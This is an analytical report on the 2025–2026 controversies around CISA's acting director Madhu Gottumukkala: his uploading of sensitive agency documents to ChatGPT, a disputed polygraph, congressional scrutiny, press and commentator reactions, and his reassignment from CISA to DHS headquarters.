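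Gottumukkala had signed the second request himself, according to *Steady State Letter To House Committee* (2025), which The Steady State, a group of former national security officials, based on press reports. The group also explained that nobody formally "fails" a polygraph. The examiner records signs of deception, no signs of deception or no opinion, and Gottumukkala's result is not publicly known. An inconclusive result would be much less damaging than a finding of deception. Polygraphs also flag some honest people, which is presumably why federal rules forbid agencies to penalise anyone on the result alone. Agencies must still look into any underlying concern, and at the end of December the group saw no public sign that DHS had done so.

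On 1 August, DHS's acting chief security officer, Michael Boyajian, suspended the security clearances of six staff involved in scheduling and approving Gottumukkala's polygraph test. He accused them of giving Gottumukkala false information about whether he had to take it. CISA put them on leave on 4 August.

One official said CISA's sensors flagged Gottumukkala's ChatGPT uploads several times that same week. If that is right, senior DHS officials were dealing with both the uploads and the polygraph in August and left him in charge. The general counsel's office may have handled both. Mazzara, then the acting general counsel, reportedly helped assess the harm from the uploads, and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, later said he thought the office was handling the polygraph investigation.

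DHS said publicly that the test was "unsanctioned", which fits its claim that the staff had misled their boss. But The Steady State argued that only the agency that owns such a programme sets the conditions for access, and that neither DHS nor CISA can waive them. If the owner required a polygraph, DHS punished the staff for telling the truth, but if it did not, they had put the acting director through a pointless test and DHS had a fair complaint. It seems more likely that the owner required one, since otherwise several people got the same rule wrong or lied about it together. The owner's written conditions would show whether a polygraph was required, and the forms Gottumukkala signed before the test would show what he had been told, but none of these documents is public.

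### The letter of 23 December 2025

Thompson wrote to Noem with James Himes, the ranking member of the House Intelligence Committee, and Eric Swalwell, the ranking member of the homeland security panel's cybersecurity subcommittee. They argued that Gottumukkala's "persistence" in seeking information he did not need and the failed polygraph test raised "serious questions about his fitness to lead CISA". They demanded a briefing by 9 January and the removal of anything derogatory about the affair from the six employees' records. They also pointed out that Noem's department routinely used polygraphs to find out who was talking to journalists, so it had little basis for objecting to one in a routine security screening.

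The three sent copies to the Republican chairmen of their committees, who, unlike ranking members, had the power to force an answer. A week later, The Steady State sent Garbarino and Thompson 13 questions to ask Noem, including who had run the examination, whether Gottumukkala had disclosed anything of concern, and what exactly the six had allegedly said.

Democrats were questioning Gottumukkala's fitness a month before the uploads became public. Nothing in their letter suggests they knew about the uploads. It mentions artificial intelligence once, as a reason cyber threats change quickly.

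### The hearing of 21 January 2026

Gottumukkala first appeared before Congress six days before the ChatGPT story, at a House Homeland Security Committee hearing with two other DHS officials. *Hearing Statement of Ranking Member Bennie G. Thompson* (Thompson, 2026), his opening remarks, is mostly about Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), one of whose agents had shot dead a US citizen, Renee Good. Thompson first mentioned the polygraph when he questioned Gottumukkala.

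Asked whether he had failed the test, Gottumukkala answered, "I do not accept the premise of that characterization." He would not discuss test results or clearances in an open session, according to Government Executive's *Democrats press CISA's acting chief over major staffing cuts* (2026). Thompson replied that CISA needed people who "pass the standard test" and said he would return to the matter.

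The quoted words in this exchange fall short of a denial, although MeriTalk reported them as one. Someone who got an unfavourable result could reject the "characterization" because he thought the test invalid, or because "failed" is not the official term. Nextgov, Government Executive's sister publication, confirmed the failed test with its own sources.

In MeriTalk's version of the answer, he also said that DHS "adjudication processes" were "currently underway". He may have meant a belated review of his own clearance, which The Steady State had said the rules required, or just as easily the case against the suspended staff.

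Garbarino was milder than Thompson but did not entirely support Gottumukkala. He told reporters that the polygraph investigation had lasted six months and that he hoped it would finish. He also said it was "probably a good thing" that someone had stopped the attempt to move Costello. Andy Ogles, the Republican who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, praised Gottumukkala for "doing more with less", according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers probe CISA leader over staffing decisions* (2026). The Republicans' account of the hearing, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Examine Responsibilities of CISA, TSA, & S&T* (2026), does not mention the polygraph.

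Tony Gonzales, a Texas Republican, urged CISA to work with the military's Cyber Command against foreign interference in elections and told Gottumukkala, "That needs to be a priority", according to Cybersecurity Dive. His remarks were closer to advice than criticism, and he also called CISA "arguably one of the most important agencies" in the government. Gottumukkala replied that it was inaccurate to claim that CISA had rolled back its election security protections. But the agency had frozen its election security programme and eliminated the team that ran it.

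Gottumukkala was no more forthcoming on other subjects. He said he knew of a plan to build a secure intelligence facility for Noem in South Dakota, but not the specifics. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, asked repeatedly whether CISA had analysed how many staff it needed, and finally told him, "You've managed to answer none of my questions". ChatGPT does not appear in the published accounts of the hearing. If the four officials are right, Gottumukkala had known for months about the department's review of his uploads, while the committee overseeing him apparently had not.

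### The hearing of 11 February 2026

Three weeks later, Gottumukkala testified before the House Appropriations subcommittee that funds DHS. The uploads had been public for 15 days and Grassley's letter was six days old, but CQ's transcript of the session, *House Appropriations Subcommittee on Homeland Security Holds Hearing on Potential DHS Shutdown* (2026), contains no question or answer about ChatGPT or the polygraph.

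The hearing's timing largely explains why no member raised the uploads directly. DHS was due to run out of money that Friday, and the subcommittee's chairman, Mark Amodei, a Nevada Republican, had called the hearing to discuss the effects of a shutdown. Witnesses from five agencies shared the session, and most members had about five minutes each. Several Democrats used theirs to talk about immigration enforcement, after federal agents had killed two US citizens in Minneapolis. Lauren Underwood, an Illinois Democrat, came closest to mentioning the uploads. She complained that acting officials ran four of the five agencies, said the administration was selling out the country's "most valuable resources and secrets", and told the witnesses she had no questions for them.

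Republicans criticised Gottumukkala most sharply, over a CISA reorganisation plan that the subcommittee had not received. Amodei gave him until six o'clock on Friday to hand over the plan or explain why there wasn't one. John Rutherford of Florida said the subcommittee had asked for it months earlier, and told CISA, "you guys have got to get your act together". Gottumukkala replied that the agency had not begun any structural reorganisation that would affect its core statutory function. Rutherford seemed unconvinced, and said Gottumukkala must have some plan if he was assigning people to where he needed them.

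Gottumukkala's answer about staff transfers at the February hearing was at odds with his January testimony. Henry Cuellar of Texas, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked how many employees each agency had sent to help with immigration enforcement. Gottumukkala said CISA had transferred about 70 people within DHS over the past year, including "a handful" to ICE. In January he had repeatedly said that no CISA staff had gone to ICE, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Government Executive quoted him as saying that reassignments had happened "not in my time", although they were under way after he arrived. No one at the hearing pointed out the discrepancy.

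His other answers were about the shutdown. He said that CISA would stop proactively scanning networks for weaknesses and that about 900 employees would have to work without pay.

The members' silence about ChatGPT at the hearing is only weak evidence that they did not care about it. Amodei let them send written questions afterwards, and someone may have asked about the uploads that way. But nobody on the subcommittee thought the uploads urgent enough to use part of their five minutes on them, even though Gottumukkala was testifying.

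### The letter of 13 March 2026

Two weeks after Gottumukkala left CISA, Walkinshaw, Swalwell and three other Democrats asked the inspectors general of DHS and the intelligence community to investigate the polygraph affair. Inspectors general can investigate independently, so the request did not depend on a Republican chairman's support or DHS's willingness to answer. The letter does not mention ChatGPT or artificial intelligence (Office of Representative Walkinshaw, 2026).

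The five Democrats mainly objected that Gottumukkala had directed a newly created "provisional investigatory unit" to examine the staff's conduct instead of referring the matter to the inspectors general. This differs from what Garbarino had said in January about the general counsel's office, though the unit may have reported to that office. The Democrats asked why DHS had used the unit and exactly how many people it had put on leave. They counted at least five employees and a contractor, while the December letter listed six employees. They said the employees were still suspended in February.

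They also asked whether Gottumukkala had followed the intelligence rules, whether he had illegally retaliated against staff, and whether CISA's chief security officer had reported the polygraph result to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, as the rules required.

The March letter contradicts the December one on whether Gottumukkala needed the intelligence. In December, Thompson, Himes and Swalwell wrote that he "did not need-to-know" it. In March, Swalwell signed a letter saying that, as acting director, Gottumukkala had a "bona fide need" for access. The official who refused the first request had objected only that the need was not urgent, which is compatible with a genuine need, but the December letter said he had no need to know.

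Each version of Gottumukkala's request suits the argument it accompanies. In December the signatories wanted to show that he had pushed for secrets he had no legitimate reason to see. The argument in March was that the rules had properly required a polygraph and that he had mistreated the people who applied them, which is easier to argue if his request was legitimate.

The December letter also reports one failed polygraph test, while the March letter reports two. Nextgov's *Lawmakers seek watchdog probe into former acting CISA chief's polygraph failures* (2026) presented the second failure as news, while MeriTalk wrote more cautiously that the lawmakers were concerned about "whether" he had failed two. The March letter cites Politico's December article for both failures, but that article reports only one. The footnote may be wrong, and the information may have come from people who had talked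 to congressional staff, since the letter relies on them elsewhere. The claim of a second failure rests on the March letter and needs better support.

### Why Democrats concentrated on the polygraph

Both House letters were about the polygraph, while the only known formal congressional inquiry into the uploads came from a Republican senator, Grassley. The December letter is weak evidence of Democrats' priorities because the uploads were not yet public. The March letter is better evidence because by then the ChatGPT story was more than six weeks old, the DHS inspector general plainly had authority to look into it, and the signatories could easily have added a sixth question about it.

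They had reasonable grounds for leaving out the ChatGPT uploads. The suspended employees still wanted their jobs and clearances back, whereas the uploads had no comparable victims and the man responsible had gone. The letter's other addressee, the intelligence community's inspector general, had no obvious role in a dispute about CISA's unclassified contracts. Grassley, who had a chairman's powers, was already asking about ChatGPT.

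Democrats did care about careless handling of CISA's data, since they wrote promptly to Andersen about the GitHub leak. In that case, though, Andersen was the sitting acting director and could still do something about the exposure.

Some members may have criticised the uploads outside letters and hearings, in interviews or online. That would have added to the pressure on Gottumukkala without obliging DHS to produce any records. Grassley himself also accounts for much of the contrast between the parties. House Republicans did not press Gottumukkala about ChatGPT on 11 February either, and Garbarino's public concern in January was about the polygraph and Costello.

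In August, five Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, to study the cuts to CISA's workforce, according to *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts* (Geller, 2026). In September, three senior House Democrats introduced a bill that would require CISA to assess whether it had the staff it needed, according to *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026). Walkinshaw had asked Gottumukkala for much the same analysis in January.

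## What commentators said in the United States and abroad

Advocates, security specialists and columnists commented extensively on the uploads, though House members said little. Few of these commentators knew more than Politico had reported, so they mostly argued about how serious the lapse was and whether to blame Gottumukkala, the people who gave him access or those who appointed him.

### Calls for his dismissal

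J.B. Branch, who campaigns on the accountability of big technology companies for the consumer group Public Citizen, called the uploads "a fireable offense" in a statement issued after Grassley opened his inquiry, and urged senators to hold a public hearing immediately. Branch said the mistake was one to expect from "an intern on their first day", not from the head of the nation's cybersecurity agency. There is no sign that the Senate held a public hearing before Gottumukkala left CISA at the end of February.

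Branch also blamed "procurement and governance failures, not just individual judgment". This fits a little awkwardly with a demand to fire one man, though the head of an agency is responsible for its governance as well as his own conduct. Public Citizen weakened its argument more by describing Gottumukkala as "authorized to upload" the documents, which went further than CISA's own statement. If someone had approved the specific uploads, that person would share the blame and dismissing Gottumukkala would be harder to justify. The wording was probably just loose, as the only support the group cited was his "special permission" to use the chatbot. Branch's call for a hearing was more convincing, because senators could have asked what the permission covered.

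*Things Were Even Worse at CISA Than We Thought*, a Security Boulevard column published after Gottumukkala had left, puts the uploads first in a list of seven complaints about his tenure. The columnist, who signs as "Shimmy," blamed the trouble on giving "unqualified people" critical jobs and wrote of the administration in general that "competence takes a back seat to loyalty." Shimmy was at least as hard on Noem, who had brought Gottumukkala from South Dakota and, according to Politico's later reporting, kept him on despite warnings.

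The uploads are not very good evidence for this argument, because plenty of experienced people have put things into chatbots that they shouldn't have. The column's other complaints, about cancelled contracts and fights with senior staff, are more relevant to whether someone can run an agency.

### What security specialists said

Several outlets treated the case as an example of "shadow AI", which ITPro's *CISA’s interim chief uploaded sensitive documents to a public version of ChatGPT* defines as the use of AI tools that an organisation's security team has not expressly authorised. Bloomberg Law used the same label and sought comment from Jennifer Ewbank, a former CIA deputy director for digital innovation. ITPro cited a survey by BlackFog, a security company, in which 49% of workers admitted using AI tools at work without approval. The label fits Gottumukkala badly, because he had authorisation,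 at least while his exception lasted.

Freestone (2026), in *CISA’s ChatGPT Incident Exposes a Bigger AI Governance Problem*, described the case more accurately. He wrote in September that the exposure began with "an authorized user, an approved exception, and an ordinary work task", and that approving a tool is not the same as governing everything people do with it. He was mainly worried about AI agents, which can act on contracts and customer records with less human involvement, and about who is responsible for what they do. That question doesn't arise with Gottumukkala, who by all accounts uploaded the files himself. But Freestone's point about approval is a good reply to anyone who thinks the exception settled the matter.

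In *Cybersecurity Chief’s AI Slip Sparks Federal Security Review*, Chris Hutchins, who runs a data consultancy, made an argument similar to Breen's. He said it was "not an AI problem" but one of "governance and workflows". But he also said that chatbots are so informal and easy to use that people let their guard down, which suggests it was partly an AI problem. Someone who would never email a contract to a stranger might paste it into a chat window and ask for a summary.

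Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, told Breen that education about privacy and security had been "largely missing from the massive push toward AI adoption". This criticism applies better to ordinary employees than to Gottumukkala, because federal staff must take training on protecting sensitive material and he ran an agency full of people who could have advised him. Raicu's other complaint, that organisations do not learn from one another's documented failures, fits him better.

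Some of these specialists had a commercial interest in presenting the incident as a warning for every organisation, though they may be right. ITPro's two experts, Alastair Paterson of Harmonic Security and Carl Wearn of Mimecast, work for security companies, and Hutchins advises businesses on data.

### Whether it was a minor lapse

No named commentator appears to have argued outright that the uploads were trivial. Paterson came closest when he told ITPro that the episode was "obviously embarrassing but not without precedent". He pointed to reports that Pentagon staff had used DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, for days before the department blocked it. He still found the CISA incident concerning.

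One could make a fuller case for leniency from the known facts. The documents were unclassified. Gottumukkala had asked for access to ChatGPT and received it, as had some other employees. CISA's sensors detected the uploads, senior officials looked into them, and nobody has shown that an outsider read the files. Other users of the chatbot were very unlikely to see them. On this view, the talk he seems to have had in August about the rules for FOUO material was about the right response, and five months later the press made a scandal out of something DHS had already dealt with.

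That is a decent argument against treating the uploads as a security disaster, but it leaves out his job. CISA tells other civilian agencies how to protect their systems and can order them to fix particular weaknesses. It can only advise most states and companies, and they are less likely to listen if its own acting director has put agency papers into a tool that his department blocks. Wearn told ITPro that managers should lead by example and set clear guidelines. Breen reported that critics online were blunter, saying "rules that bend for leadership are rules that fail". In the BlackFog survey, 69% of top executives said they were often happy to put speed ahead of privacy, so many of them presumably set a bad example.

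The argument that leaders set an example justifies holding Gottumukkala to a higher standard than a junior employee. It does not make the uploads more harmful, and it is weaker for the months before January, when hardly anyone outside DHS knew about them. But the CISA staff who handled his request had seen him get a tool that most of the department could not use.

CISA's response to the story also set an example. The agency defended its acting director's permission to use ChatGPT, when it could have admitted that he had made a mistake and explained to other agencies how to avoid repeating it. An admission wouldn't have satisfied Branch, who said this was "not a teachable moment", but it would probably have done more for the agency's credibility.

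### Conservatives and the attacks on his origin

Gottumukkala seems to have had no prominent conservative defenders outside the government. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a newswire with ties to the conservative Daily Caller, covered Politico's story in *US Cyber Defense Agency Head Posted Sensitive Information Online*, a straight account that includes CISA's reply but does not defend him.

Some of President Trump's supporters attacked Gottumukkala for being Indian. Raw Story's *Trump's cybersecurity chief under fire from MAGA for 'unmistakably racist reasons'* quotes Ja'han Jones, a columnist for the news channel MS NOW, who wrote on 30 January that many responses from pro-Trump accounts were "basically just racist attacks". Andrew Torba, who founded the far-right social network Gab, wrote that "any random midwestern White guy from a corn field" would be far better qualified. The Providence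 Society, an anti-immigration group, complained that "foreign born immigrants" were in charge of the country's cyber defence. AlterNet's *MAGA hurls racist attacks at Trump official* describes other posts, including one that answered Gottumukkala's name with a picture of Hitler and another that showed the signing of the Declaration of Independence and remarked that nobody in it had his name.

It is hard to say how common such posts were. AlterNet and Raw Story, both left-leaning sites, relied on Jones's column, and his "many" was an impression, not a count. But the posts leave little doubt about what the posters objected to. Cybersecurity Dive and Security Boulevard both made a reasonable complaint about Gottumukkala's experience without mentioning his background. Torba turned that complaint into a claim that any white man would be good enough for the job.

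Jones contrasted this with the reaction when members of Trump's Cabinet accidentally shared war plans with a journalist. He wrote that nobody insulted those officials over their ethnicity. He also said the attacks followed similar ones on Kash Patel, the FBI director, and Vivek Ramaswamy, a candidate for governor of Ohio. Both men were born in the United States, so the hostility cannot be only about immigrants holding sensitive jobs.

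### Coverage abroad

Foreign reaction was limited to press coverage. No foreign government or cyber agency is known to have commented, which isn't very surprising, since allied agencies work closely with CISA and had little to gain from commenting on how its acting director handled his own country's unclassified contracts.

Most foreign articles retold Politico's story with little reporting of their own. They differed mainly in how they introduced Gottumukkala, which depended more on an outlet's readers than on its country.

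In India, Asianet Newsable ran a report from the news agency ANI that opened with the uploads and the security alerts and did not mention that Gottumukkala was Indian. India Weekly's *Trump's cyber security chief Madhu Gottumukkala, uploaded sensitive government files to ChatGPT* led with the president. The regional press was more interested in his background. Hyderabad Mail's *Who Is Madhu Gottumukkala* introduced him as an "Andhra-Born Cybersecurity Leader" and a graduate of Andhra University. He was more or less local to its readers, since Hyderabad was the capital of Andhra Pradesh until the state split in 2014.

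The Indian American press did much the same. The American Bazaar called him the "Indian American interim director" of CISA in its first sentence and ended by listing his four degrees, including one in electronics from Andhra University. It also linked to articles on Trump's $100,000 fee for H-1B work visas and on how Indian Americans should respond to a changing political climate. American Kahani's later headline about his removal also began with "Indian American". Community newspapers identify people this way whether the news is good or bad, and neither outlet suggested that his origin had anything to do with the uploads.

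Gulf News, in the United Arab Emirates, also led with Gottumukkala's origin. Lacsina's article, *Indian-origin US cyber agency chief uploaded sensitive files to ChatGPT*, followed the headline with a line about "concerns over AI, data handling". Indians are the largest foreign community in the Emirates, which probably explains the emphasis on his origin.

British outlets showed no interest in Gottumukkala's background. The Independent called him "Trump's head of cyber security" without mentioning it, and ended by citing a Gallup poll in which 12% of American adults said they used AI at work every day. ITPro, which writes for people who manage company technology, began with the risk and promised that experts would explain "why you should never do that".

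In Pakistan, The Express Tribune's *Trump-appointed cybersecurity chief flagged for sharing internal files on ChatGPT* (2026), which the newspaper filed under "Pop Culture & Art", also led with the president. "Trump-appointed" is not quite right, because Noem chose him for CISA. She had also given him his job in South Dakota, but none of these outlets put her first. Her name would have meant much less to readers abroad than Trump's.

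### Errors that spread

The most damaging mistake was calling the documents classified, which they were not. Da Costa made it in the opening summary of *U.S. Acting Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files to ChatGPT*, and the phrase "Confidential Files" in Rude Vulture's headline could mislead readers in the same way. AlterNet contradicted itself in one sentence, reporting that none of the documents was classified but that they were reportedly "classified as" for official use only.

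Other outlets implied that Gottumukkala had breached his agency's security. An IBTimes UK headline included the phrase "Bypassing Own Agency's Security", though the article says that he asked for authorisation.

Gottumukkala sent the files to OpenAI but did not put them on a public page. The Daily Caller News Foundation's phrase "Posted Sensitive Information Online" could suggest that he had published them. NEXTA, a Belarusian opposition outlet, called them "accessible to everyone" in a post reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Who Is Madhu Gottumukkala?*

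Some of the errors favoured Gottumukkala. Breen wrote that he had uploaded the documents "accidentally", and the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Cybersecurity Chief’s AI Slip Sparks Federal Security Review* repeated the word when it publicised Raicu's comments. Gottumukkala may not have thought about the marking, but nothing in the officials' account suggests that he uploaded the files by accident. ITPro reported that the DHS review had found no classified material among them, and Pandagle wrote that an investigation had confirmed this. Both presented a remark by anonymous officials as an official finding, although the review's conclusions were unknown.

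Lacsina wrote that CISA had granted the exception as part of "an initiative to explore AI tools", which makes it sound like a planned trial. In the quoted statements, McCarthy mentioned the administration's enthusiasm for AI but no such initiative. Lacsina also quoted CISA as calling Gottumukkala's access "temporary and limited", but McCarthy's words were "short-term and limited".

A later research note on the case claimed that nobody had acted on the security alerts. That contradicts the officials' account of the DHS review and the August meetings. In his letter, Grassley cited both the review and Gottumukkala's talks with senior officials. The note's claim may have been about discipline, since no penalty for the uploads has become public.

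## His removal from CISA

On Thursday 26 February 2026, 30 days after Politico reported the uploads, DHS moved Gottumukkala from CISA to its headquarters as "director of strategic implementation". It replaced him with Nick Andersen, the political appointee who ran CISA's cybersecurity division. DHS did not cite the uploads or any other failing as a reason. By then Gottumukkala had also fallen out with his chief information officer, let an important scanning licence lapse and lost the support of several of Trump's other appointees, so the uploads were one plausible cause among several.

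### The month before the move

In February, Gottumukkala faced demands from Congress that he is not known to have met. Amodei's deadline for the reorganisation plan was 13 February, and Grassley's deadline passed on 19 February without a public reply. In the week he was removed, CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same* reported that Amodei and Garbarino had been seeking the agency's plans "to no avail".

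That article was the fullest account of how far CISA's reputation had fallen, and the criticism came from both parties. Garbarino called Trump's first year back in office "a tough year for the agency". Thompson did not think Gottumukkala was "up to the task" and suspected that Noem simply liked a fellow South Dakotan. An industry source doubted anyone would argue that Gottumukkala was doing a great job. But much of the article covered problems no acting director could have solved, such as Trump's hostility to CISA since the 2020 election and the Senate's failure to confirm Plankey. Some interviewees mainly blamed Congress.

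CyberScoop named two people on the right who were concerned about the ChatGPT uploads, Grassley and the activist Laura Loomer, whose remarks it described as "racially tinged". It reported that others were more troubled by the polygraph. A former national security official from the Trump administration said that when a leader has security issues, "you should find another place for them to go", and that DHS had plenty of competent people who could run CISA until Plankey arrived. DHS did roughly what the official suggested within days.

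Kate DiEmidio, formerly CISA's director of legislative affairs, noted Gottumukkala's technical skills, and Garbarino wanted to give him the benefit of the doubt as "the technical guy that has been given a non-technical job to do". Garbarino was politely saying that Gottumukkala was in the wrong job, which would explain his trouble with staff and with Congress. It doesn't explain the uploads very well, because a technical person should know where a file goes when someone sends it to an outside company's chatbot.

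He also did more for CISA's staffing than his critics tended to mention. In November 2025 he told DHS's leaders in a memo that CISA needed to hire more people to counter Russian and Chinese hackers, according to New India Abroad's *Madhu Gottumukkala reassigned from CISA to DHS director*, which summarises Politico's reporting. He had spent the previous six months carrying out cuts, so the memo may have come too late to win many people over.

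### How DHS and CISA's staff described him

In a DHS statement confirming the move, an official said Gottumukkala had "done a remarkable job in a thankless task" and had "tackled the woke, weaponized, and bloated bureaucracy that existed at CISA", and credited him with "wrangling contracts" to save taxpayers money. The next day a senior DHS official said his new job was part of Noem's "broader efforts to stop waste, fraud and abuse", according to Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS*. This was the closest DHS came to giving a reason, and although it explains why the department wanted him at headquarters, it doesn't explain why he was removed from CISA.

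One CISA employee told Cybersecurity Dive that Gottumukkala "was clearly the wrong person" to lead the agency. Another called Andersen's appointment the best thing that had happened since the new administration came in. A US official used an expletive to describe the state of CISA and said Gottumukkala had not brought the agency the confidence it needed, "both with the employees and with the public".

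All of these people were anonymous, including the DHS official who praised him. The employees are unlikely to be a fair sample, since people content with their boss have less reason to call a reporter. Still, four of them welcomed the change, and the site quoted nobody who regretted it. The quoted employees mostly talked about Andersen and what they hoped he would do. None mentioned ChatGPT, although the site itself listed the uploads among the episodes that had embarrassed staff.

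Andersen had the background Gottumukkala lacked. He had been chief information officer of the Coast Guard and then of the Navy, had worked in the Energy Department's cybersecurity division, and had been Vermont's chief information security officer. He joined CISA in September 2025, after the uploads, and had no part in the August meetings about them.

### The dispute with Robert Costello

On Thursday 15 January, Costello, the chief information officer whose office had handled the ChatGPT request, learned he had about a week to choose between moving to another part of DHS and resigning. The government calls this a "management-directed reassignment", and officials often treat it as a way to force someone out. TechRepublic's *Acting CISA Director Pushed to Remove Agency CIO* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report of 18 January, cites three anonymous officials who all said Gottumukkala had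 personally approved the order.

Andersen and other political appointees had not been told, and one of the three officials said they "raised hell" when they found out. DHS headquarters paused the order and then dropped it before the end of Friday. McCarthy would not discuss the case but said that decisions about senior staff were made "at the highest levels" of DHS headquarters and not by one individual. If that was true of Costello, headquarters had approved the order and then withdrew it within a day or so.

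To explain the falling-out, two of the officials said Costello often pushed back on policy, and two said he and Gottumukkala had disagreed over contracting decisions. Nobody in the published summaries says that Gottumukkala wanted him gone because of ChatGPT. Their August meeting about the uploads may have soured relations, but Gottumukkala then waited five months to act. It is only a guess, but the attempt to remove Costello may have given his admirers a fresh reason to talk to reporters, which would help explain why the story of the uploads came out 11 days after headquarters dropped the order.

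On 26 February, hours before DHS moved Gottumukkala, Costello received a second transfer order. Kevin Diana, CISA's acting head of human resources, reportedly received one too. On Tuesday 3 March, Costello announced on LinkedIn that he was leaving the federal government after 23 years, according to MeriTalk's *Bob Costello Exiting CISA Amid More CISA Leadership Shakeups*. Some reports say he was reassigned and others say he resigned, and both are correct.

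It is less clear who was behind the second order. Cybersecurity Dive wrote that Gottumukkala had "finally succeeded" in removing him. But FedScoop's *DHS CISO, deputy CISO exit amid reported IT leadership overhaul* describes a wider effort, begun while Noem was still in charge, to bring the technology offices of DHS's agencies under department headquarters. Two former DHS officials told FedScoop that McCord, the department's chief information officer, was filling vacancies in those offices with people from headquarters. The department's two most senior information security officials were also leaving.

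Later events suggest that DHS headquarters at least supported the order. In January, Andersen had objected to losing Costello, and by the evening of 26 February he was running CISA. If the order had come only from Gottumukkala, Andersen could presumably have asked DHS to withdraw it, as DHS had done six weeks earlier. Instead Costello left, and Andersen thanked him for his "commitment, integrity, and impact". Costello may also have wanted to leave by then, or DHS may have wanted to end the feud by moving both men on the same day.

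The January attempt probably hurt Gottumukkala more within the administration than the uploads did. It turned fellow political appointees against him, and DHS could not dismiss them as career staff who resented Trump's reforms. Garbarino publicly welcomed the attempt's failure, and one of the appointees who had objected to it later replaced Gottumukkala.

### The scanning licence

Gottumukkala also decided not to renew a $30 million licence that CISA staff used to find vulnerable internet-connected devices across the government before hackers did. Four current officials told Politico that he gave little notice before the licence expired. They also said he had ended some other major contracts without properly considering what they did for CISA's defences or alerting staff so they could find workarounds.

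Politico wrote that he let the contract run out, though some later coverage says he cancelled it. A new agency head may well decide that a licence costs too much, and this one cost about 1% of CISA's budget of roughly $3 billion. The officials' more serious complaint was the short notice. According to New India Abroad, he also had no replacement ready. If so, CISA lost some of its ability to spot weaknesses in other departments' networks, which could matter far more to the country's security than a few contracting papers on OpenAI's servers. No published account says how long the gap lasted or whether hackers took advantage of it.

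However, the lapsed licence is a poor explanation for his removal. It helps explain why CISA's staff wanted him gone, but Noem's department evidently counted contract cuts among his achievements. DHS praised him for this kind of saving, and a senior official told Nextgov/FCW that he would "continue his work to save taxpayer money" in his new post (*CISA acting director moved to new DHS role*).

### The warnings to Noem

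The best evidence about why Noem acted comes from Sakellariadis's *Canceled Contracts, a Failed Polygraph and Personal Disputes*, which Politico published on 28 February, two days after the move. He interviewed 13 cyber officials for it, nine current and four former, many more than the four who had described the uploads. Dakota Free Press, a South Dakota blog that is very hostile to Noem, quotes the article at length in *Noem Transfers DSU Grad from DHS Cybersecurity Position Day After Rough Meeting*.

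The 13 officials said his tenure was so chaotic that it hampered CISA's work. Staff complained that he often lashed out at them and did not take responsibility for his mistakes, and nearly a dozen employees lost their jobs as a result. He reassigned his own chief of staff after a dispute over authority. He also suspended an employee for two months because a camera caught the employee making an obscene gesture at his parked Tesla Cybertruck. India-West's *Madhu Gottumukkala Out As Cybersecurity Chief* adds Politico's report that he surprised officials at his first classified briefing by asking about cyber threats from India rather than Russia and China.

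Two administration officials told Noem as early as November 2025 that Gottumukkala should not be in charge of CISA, three current cybersecurity officials who knew about the conversations told Sakellariadis. Two of them said that Noem hesitated because she and her adviser Corey Lewandowski, once Trump's campaign manager, feared that removing him would reflect badly on her. She was already under heavy pressure over the immigration crackdown. The claim about her motives is second-hand and DHS is not known to have confirmed it, but it would explain why she kept him so long and why the department praised him so warmly when he left.

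In November, the public did not know about the uploads, and Politico did not report the polygraph until late December. The attempt to remove Costello had not happened yet. At least two officials therefore wanted him out before the press reported any of the scandals he became known for.

The uploads may still have contributed to the warnings. DHS had known about them since August, when its senior officials were assessing the harm. The two officials who went to Noem may have had them in mind, but they may equally have been thinking of the polygraph, the contracts or his temper. The published excerpts do not include the reasons they gave her, which would be the best guide to how much the uploads mattered inside the department.

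### Cause, aggravation or pretext

The uploads were almost certainly not the main cause of his removal. If DHS had thought they disqualified him from running CISA, it could have moved him in August or September. Instead, it kept him in the post for another six months and then gave him a job at its own headquarters. The department might have learned something worse about the uploads in February, but nothing suggests that it did.

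The uploads also do not look like a pretext for his removal, because DHS never cited them as a reason. An administration that wanted him out for other reasons could have cited them to appear tough on security. But DHS had defended his use of ChatGPT in January, so blaming him for it a month later would have meant contradicting its own agency.

Publicity about the uploads seems most likely to have made an existing problem worse. If Noem kept him because removing him would look bad, every embarrassing story made keeping him look bad too. Politico published three such stories between 21 December and 27 January. The ChatGPT one was the easiest for the general public to understand, because hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT and few know what a controlled access program is.

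Bringing in Grassley may have been the uploads' most important effect. Noem was due to testify before his Judiciary Committee on Tuesday 3 March, five days after the move. If anyone asked about Grassley's unanswered letter, she could now say that Gottumukkala no longer ran CISA. Politico's report on the reassignment was headlined *Acting head of the nation’s cyber agency reassigned amid rising congressional scrutiny* (Nickel, Miller and Sakellariadis). But the timing only suggests that the hearing influenced Noem. CyberScoop's article and the second order to Costello came in the same week as the move, and no official is known to have said that the hearing played a part.

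Dakota Free Press offered another theory, that Noem acted out of frustration after a hostile private meeting on 25 February with Delia Ramirez, a Democratic congresswoman from Illinois. This is hard to believe because, by Ramirez's account, the meeting was about immigration enforcement, and moving the head of CISA would have done nothing to satisfy her.

Gottumukkala would probably have lost the post within a few months even without the ChatGPT uploads. DHS said it was looking forward to Plankey's confirmation, which would have ended Gottumukkala's time as acting director. A week after his removal, Trump fired the DHS secretary who had protected Gottumukkala.

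### Noem and Gottumukkala afterwards

Trump fired Noem on 5 March and named Mullin, then a Republican senator from Oklahoma, to replace her, though FedScoop reported that she would stay until the end of the month. She was the first Cabinet secretary to leave in his second term, and she became special envoy for a new security initiative in the Western Hemisphere, according to Michigan Public's *Trump fires Kristi Noem as DHS chief* (2026). CISA seems to have had little to do with her firing. Bloomberg Government's *‘As Dead as Fried Chicken’* (2026) attributes it to an advertising campaign that starred Noem and cost nearly $250 million. She told a Senate committee on 3 March that the contract had gone out to competitive bidding, and admitted to the House the next day that it had not.

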